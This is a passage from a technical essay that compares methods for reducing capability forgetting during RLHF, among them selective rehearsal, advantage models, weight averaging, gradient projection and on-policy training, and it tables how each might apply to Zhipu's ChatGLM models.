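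Zhipu's task-specific answers avoid that problem because people wrote or annotated them. They also teach things that pretraining text can't. Web text contains plenty of JSON, which would help a model close its brackets, but it would rarely show an assistant replying to a request with only JSON, and it wouldn't teach ChatGLM its own name. But a small set of chosen answers would probably have done little for InstructGPT's translation. InstructGPT's experiments are good evidence that next-token prediction during PPO can preserve broad abilities, given a very large amount of text, though they don't test Zhipu's much smaller remedy.

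### Selective rehearsal at Tencent

In an experiment closer to Zhipu's case, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) at Tencent used PPO to train BLOOMZ-176B, an open multilingual model. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* reports two of the problems that Zhipu later described: the reward model gave very different scores to different tasks, and after PPO the model was worse at things it had done well after SFT.

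Their remedy for the forgetting, selective rehearsal, works as follows:

1. The SFT model answers the PPO prompts.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the prompts by meaning, so that each group roughly matches a skill.
3. The developers keep the highest-scoring answers in each group.
4. During PPO, the policy also trains on these answers by next-token prediction, with a weight of 0.01.

The replayed answers are the model's own, and the prompts come from the PPO set rather than the SFT data. Peng and colleagues chose this so that rehearsal would add no new information to the comparison. They note that the pairs could also come from data on specific skills the model must not forget, which is essentially what Zhipu's supervised term does.

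They also replaced the reward model with an "advantage model", which estimates how much better an answer is than the policy's average answer to the same prompt. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(a_w-a_l)+\log\sigma(m-a_w)+\log\sigma(m+a_l)\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary pairwise loss. The other two discourage scores above $m$ for the preferred answer and below $-m$ for the rejected one, with $m$ set to 2.5. If annotators always rank a pair the same way, the loss is lowest when the scores are $m/3$ and $-m/3$, or 0.83 and −0.83. The advantage model thus serves roughly the same purpose as Zhipu's score penalty and reference reward combined.

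GPT-4 compared each trained model with the SFT model on 1,704 held-out SFT examples, which test forgetting, and on 2,623 new RLHF prompts. The margins in the table are wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Training | Wins on SFT examples (%) | Losses on SFT examples (%) | Margin on SFT examples | Margin on RLHF prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 16.87 | 29.28 | −12.41 | +0.10 |
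| PPO, advantage model | 9.70 | 8.44 | +1.26 | +4.49 |
| PPO, advantage model and rehearsal | 10.30 | 7.95 | +2.35 | +6.01 |

The first row shows a clear case of what Zhipu calls capability forgetting. Peng and colleagues measured a loss of 12.4 points, nearly eight standard errors, relative to the SFT model on the kind of prompt that SFT covered.

The advantage model accounts for 13.7 of the 14.8 points regained. Rehearsal added the other 1.1, which is about the standard error of a single margin. No run combined rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, so the experiment can't show whether rehearsal alone would have prevented the forgetting.

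This weakly supports replay and fairly strongly supports controlling the reward, although Zhipu presented its own reward changes as a way to stabilize training. Less intense training overall doesn't obviously explain the results, because all three models tied with the SFT model on about 75% of the RLHF prompts. The results still don't show that Zhipu's supervised term did little, because a weight of 0.01 is low and a general sample of good answers might contain hardly any that give the model's name.

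### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares eight remedies, mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. The model was first instruction-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations. In each round of RLHF, it generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation declined steadily relative to the instruction-tuned model. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and got worse later, so testing only early in training would have shown no loss on them.

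The remedy that did best needs no old data and no further training. It averages each parameter of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with the same parameter afterwards, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

A parameter that went from 0.40 to 0.50 becomes 0.44 if $\alpha$ is 0.4. A developer can vary $\alpha$ to choose how much reward to give up to keep more of the old ability.

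At a given reward, averaging preserved more capability than nearly all the other methods that use no old data. The other methods were early stopping, two penalties on parameter changes, distillation from the starting model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. With PPO, averaging also gave a better trade-off than KL weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The paper reports these results as curves, so it's hard to tell how many points better averaging was.

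Replaying pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, was better than averaging for reading comprehension and worse for common sense and translation. The paper's introduction contradicts these results, saying that averaging was better for both reading comprehension and translation. The replay set held up to four times as much text as the RLHF data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is 0.13% of the pretraining data, although the paper gives 0.03%. Either way, a random sample that small may contain too few examples of any particular skill.

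#### Why averaging might beat a KL penalty

A simple calculation suggests that averaging should be no better than a larger KL weight. Suppose that averaging the parameters also averages the logits. The averaged policy is then

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

If $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy under a KL penalty, it is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. The averaged policy is then proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\alpha r/\beta)$, which is the best policy for a KL weight of $\beta/\alpha$. Averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ would therefore have the same effect as halving every reward gap. In the earlier example, halving the gaps protected ChatGLM's name but lost most of the improvement on the other prompt.

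Since averaging did beat the KL penalty, either real networks depart from this approximation or PPO with a large penalty falls short of the ideal policy. The paper favors an explanation of the first kind. Two models can rely on different features of a text to do similar tasks, and an average that uses both sets of features is less likely to fail. In its simplified theory, each model uses $n$ features, of which $n_o$ are common to both, and each feature fails with probability $p$. Accuracy increases with

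$$(1-p)\sqrt{n}\quad\text{for one model and}\quad(1-p)\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\quad\text{for the average.}$$

The two are equal if the models use identical features, and the second is 41% larger if they share none. Averaging brings no gain for unrelated tasks.

A network's lower layers probably do work that all tasks need, such as representing word meanings, so averaging should help most there. Consistent with this, averaging only the first 8 of 26 layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. Setting a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the network gave a better trade-off than using a single $\alpha$, whether the model was trained with rejection sampling, DPO or PPO.

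Averaging would be the easiest remedy to try on ChatGLM, because it takes only two saved models and an evaluation. Another reason to try it is that Qiu's merged model scored higher than every student he trained. But averaging can't be targeted at particular behaviors, so Zhipu would have to check separately that the model still gives its name and produces JSON correctly.

### Gradient projection

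A newer method, described in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tries to remove only the part of each training update that harms old abilities. It builds on the fact that a small update changes a reference loss, such as the next-token loss on truthful answers, by approximately the inner product of the loss's gradient and the update. An update at right angles to the gradient therefore leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

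Every few steps, the training program computes a gradient for each reference dataset and turns the gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$. It then subtracts their components from the gradient $g$ of the new objective:

$$\tilde g=g-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

With a gradient of (3, 4) and a single reference direction (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). The rule removes the component along the reference direction whether it would hurt or help the old ability.

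Sun and colleagues tested this by safety-training Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. The table shows their DPO results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and StrongReject, which tests how well it resists harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 ordinary examples, a form of replay.

| Training | Llama, IFEval | Llama, StrongReject | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, StrongReject |
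|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.28 | 56.59 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| DPO | 41.22 | 97.66 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 63.36 | 73.22 | 62.48 | 50.12 |
| DPO with LoRA | 58.99 | 87.35 | 61.55 | 68.96 |
| DPO with general data | 64.51 | 57.28 | 62.85 | 46.89 |
| DPO with projection | 63.77 | 85.89 | 63.40 | 72.64 |

Plain DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points, or 141 of the test's 541 prompts. Replaying general data recovered most of that loss but returned the StrongReject score almost to its starting value, largely canceling the safety training. Weight averaging recovered nearly as much on IFEval and kept about 40% of the safety gain. Projection matched averaging on IFEval and kept about 70% of the safety gain, the best combination among the Llama results.

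The paper's summary figure is less convincing. It averages the relative changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the result. For Llama after SFT and then DPO, projection raised this average from 19.74% to 32.98%, an improvement of 13.24 points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama originally scored 1.90%. After training, it scored 0.28% without projection and 3.28% with it, and this difference alone added 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement. The results on individual tests are a better guide, as Sun and colleagues advise.

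Projection uses the direction of the reference gradient and ignores its size, so in principle it could protect an answer such as ChatGLM's name from the first step, when the supervised term is still weak. Like the supervised term, however, it protects only what the reference examples cover, so a developer still has to know which abilities to protect. With only helpfulness examples as a reference, Qwen scored 1.94% on SimpleQA after DPO, compared with 3.17% with truthfulness examples.

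The method needs only 100 to 200 examples per reference direction, but it lengthens training. In one comparison, SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with general data took a little over 4 hours. Sun and colleagues didn't test the method with PPO, Zhipu's main algorithm.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Reinforcement learning can also leave old abilities almost intact without any remedy. *RL's Razor* reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, the researchers trained dozens of models, some with SFT and others with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. The GRPO models improved at the new task while their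 scores on these benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models reached the same accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, and they lost the most when that task was mathematics.

The explanation depends on how far each method moves the model. Suppose a task accepts any even digit as an answer, and the starting model gives "4" a probability of 0.3 and "8" a probability of 0.1, with the rest on odd digits. Reinforcement learning reinforces the correct answers the model already samples, so it tends toward 75% "4" and 25% "8", a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. A dataset of written answers might contain only "8". A policy that matched it would be just as correct but would have a divergence of 2.30.

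The researchers ran a similar test with a small image network. There, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the language models. They also used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to the starting model. It forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the training data, not the algorithm.

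*Retaining by Doing* supports this with other comparisons. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, preserved old abilities as well as GRPO did. SFT on answers written by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of every epoch reduced it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the main finding as RL producing comparable or higher gains than SFT on the target tasks, with substantially less forgetting.

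If this also holds for ChatGLM, DPO should cause more forgetting than PPO, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. On AlignBench, DPO lowered five of ChatGLM's category scores by an average of 0.29 points, and PPO lowered five by an average of 0.12. The larger average drop under DPO is consistent with this prediction, but nearly all of the individual drops are within the noise.

InstructGPT is a counterexample, since its PPO training was on-policy and still lowered its SQuADv2 score by 18 points. The type of reward is one likely reason. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, GRPO stops changing the policy on a prompt once every sampled answer is right. A learned preference score has no such limit, so training can keep moving the model toward a longer or friendlier style on every prompt. The two on-policy papers don't test this explanation, because they compare reinforcement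 learning with SFT, not different kinds of reward.

### How small the tax can be

Preference training doesn't always cause measurable regression. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B passed only 6 fewer of IFEval's 541 prompts, and its MMLU score went from 73.50 to 73.43. GLM4-9B's MMLU score stayed the same under GRPO. Some abilities improve, as when PPO raised InstructGPT's RTE score almost 10 points above GPT-3's.

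However, a small tax can mean that the training changed little. DPO raised Qwen's StrongReject score by 19 points and Llama's by 41. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with SFT and then DPO, its StrongReject score reached 95.53, close to Llama's after DPO, but its IFEval score fell to 51.94. At a similar level of safety, Qwen's tax was substantial, though only about half of Llama's.

Size alone is a poor guide to whether a model like ChatGLM-32B would lose abilities. Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less. After DPO on safety data, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 lost 35 of the 122 IFEval prompts it had got right, the 3B version 12 of 296, and the 7B version 6 of 348. But SFT on the same data shows no such trend, with losses of 29, 18 and 38 prompts. In InstructGPT, the largest model lost the most, as PPO lowered the SQuADv2 score by 10.8 points at 1.3B, 10.0 at 6B and 17.8 at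 175B. Poorer tuning might explain part of the larger drop at 175B, because Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model and a 6B critic for every size and tried only two learning rates at 175B.

### The remedies side by side

The table lists Zhipu's remedies alongside those from other developers. "Used" means Zhipu applied the remedy to a ChatGLM or GLM model but published no comparison that isolates its effect on forgetting.

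| Remedy | What it constrains | Data it needs | Measured benefit on other models | Tested on ChatGLM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger KL penalty | Answers to RLHF prompts | None | InstructGPT 1.3B: losses remained at 100 times the usual weight | KL penalty used |
| Pretraining text during PPO | Prediction of general text | A large sample of pretraining text | InstructGPT 175B: SQuADv2 from 51.95 to 69.93 | No |
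| Supervised term on chosen tasks | Particular written answers | A small annotated set | No close test | Used |
| Selective rehearsal | The SFT model's best answers | RLHF prompts | BLOOMZ-176B: 1.1 points, within noise | No |
| Centered and bounded rewards | The level and spread of scores | Preference pairs | BLOOMZ-176B: 13.7 points | Similar measures used |
| Weight averaging | Distance from the earlier parameters | None | Llama 3.1-8B: IFEval from 41.22 to 63.36, with much of the safety gain lost | No |
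| Gradient projection | The direction of each update | A few hundred examples | Llama 3.1-8B: IFEval from 41.22 to 63.77, with less of the safety gain lost | No |
| Cross-entropy term in DPO | The probability of preferred answers | The same preference pairs | Higher GSM8K accuracy in one study, worse results over several rounds in another | Used |
| Distillation from checkpoints | Token probabilities on earlier prompts | Earlier prompts and saved models | A 1.5B model: 5.77 points on average | Used in GLM-5 |
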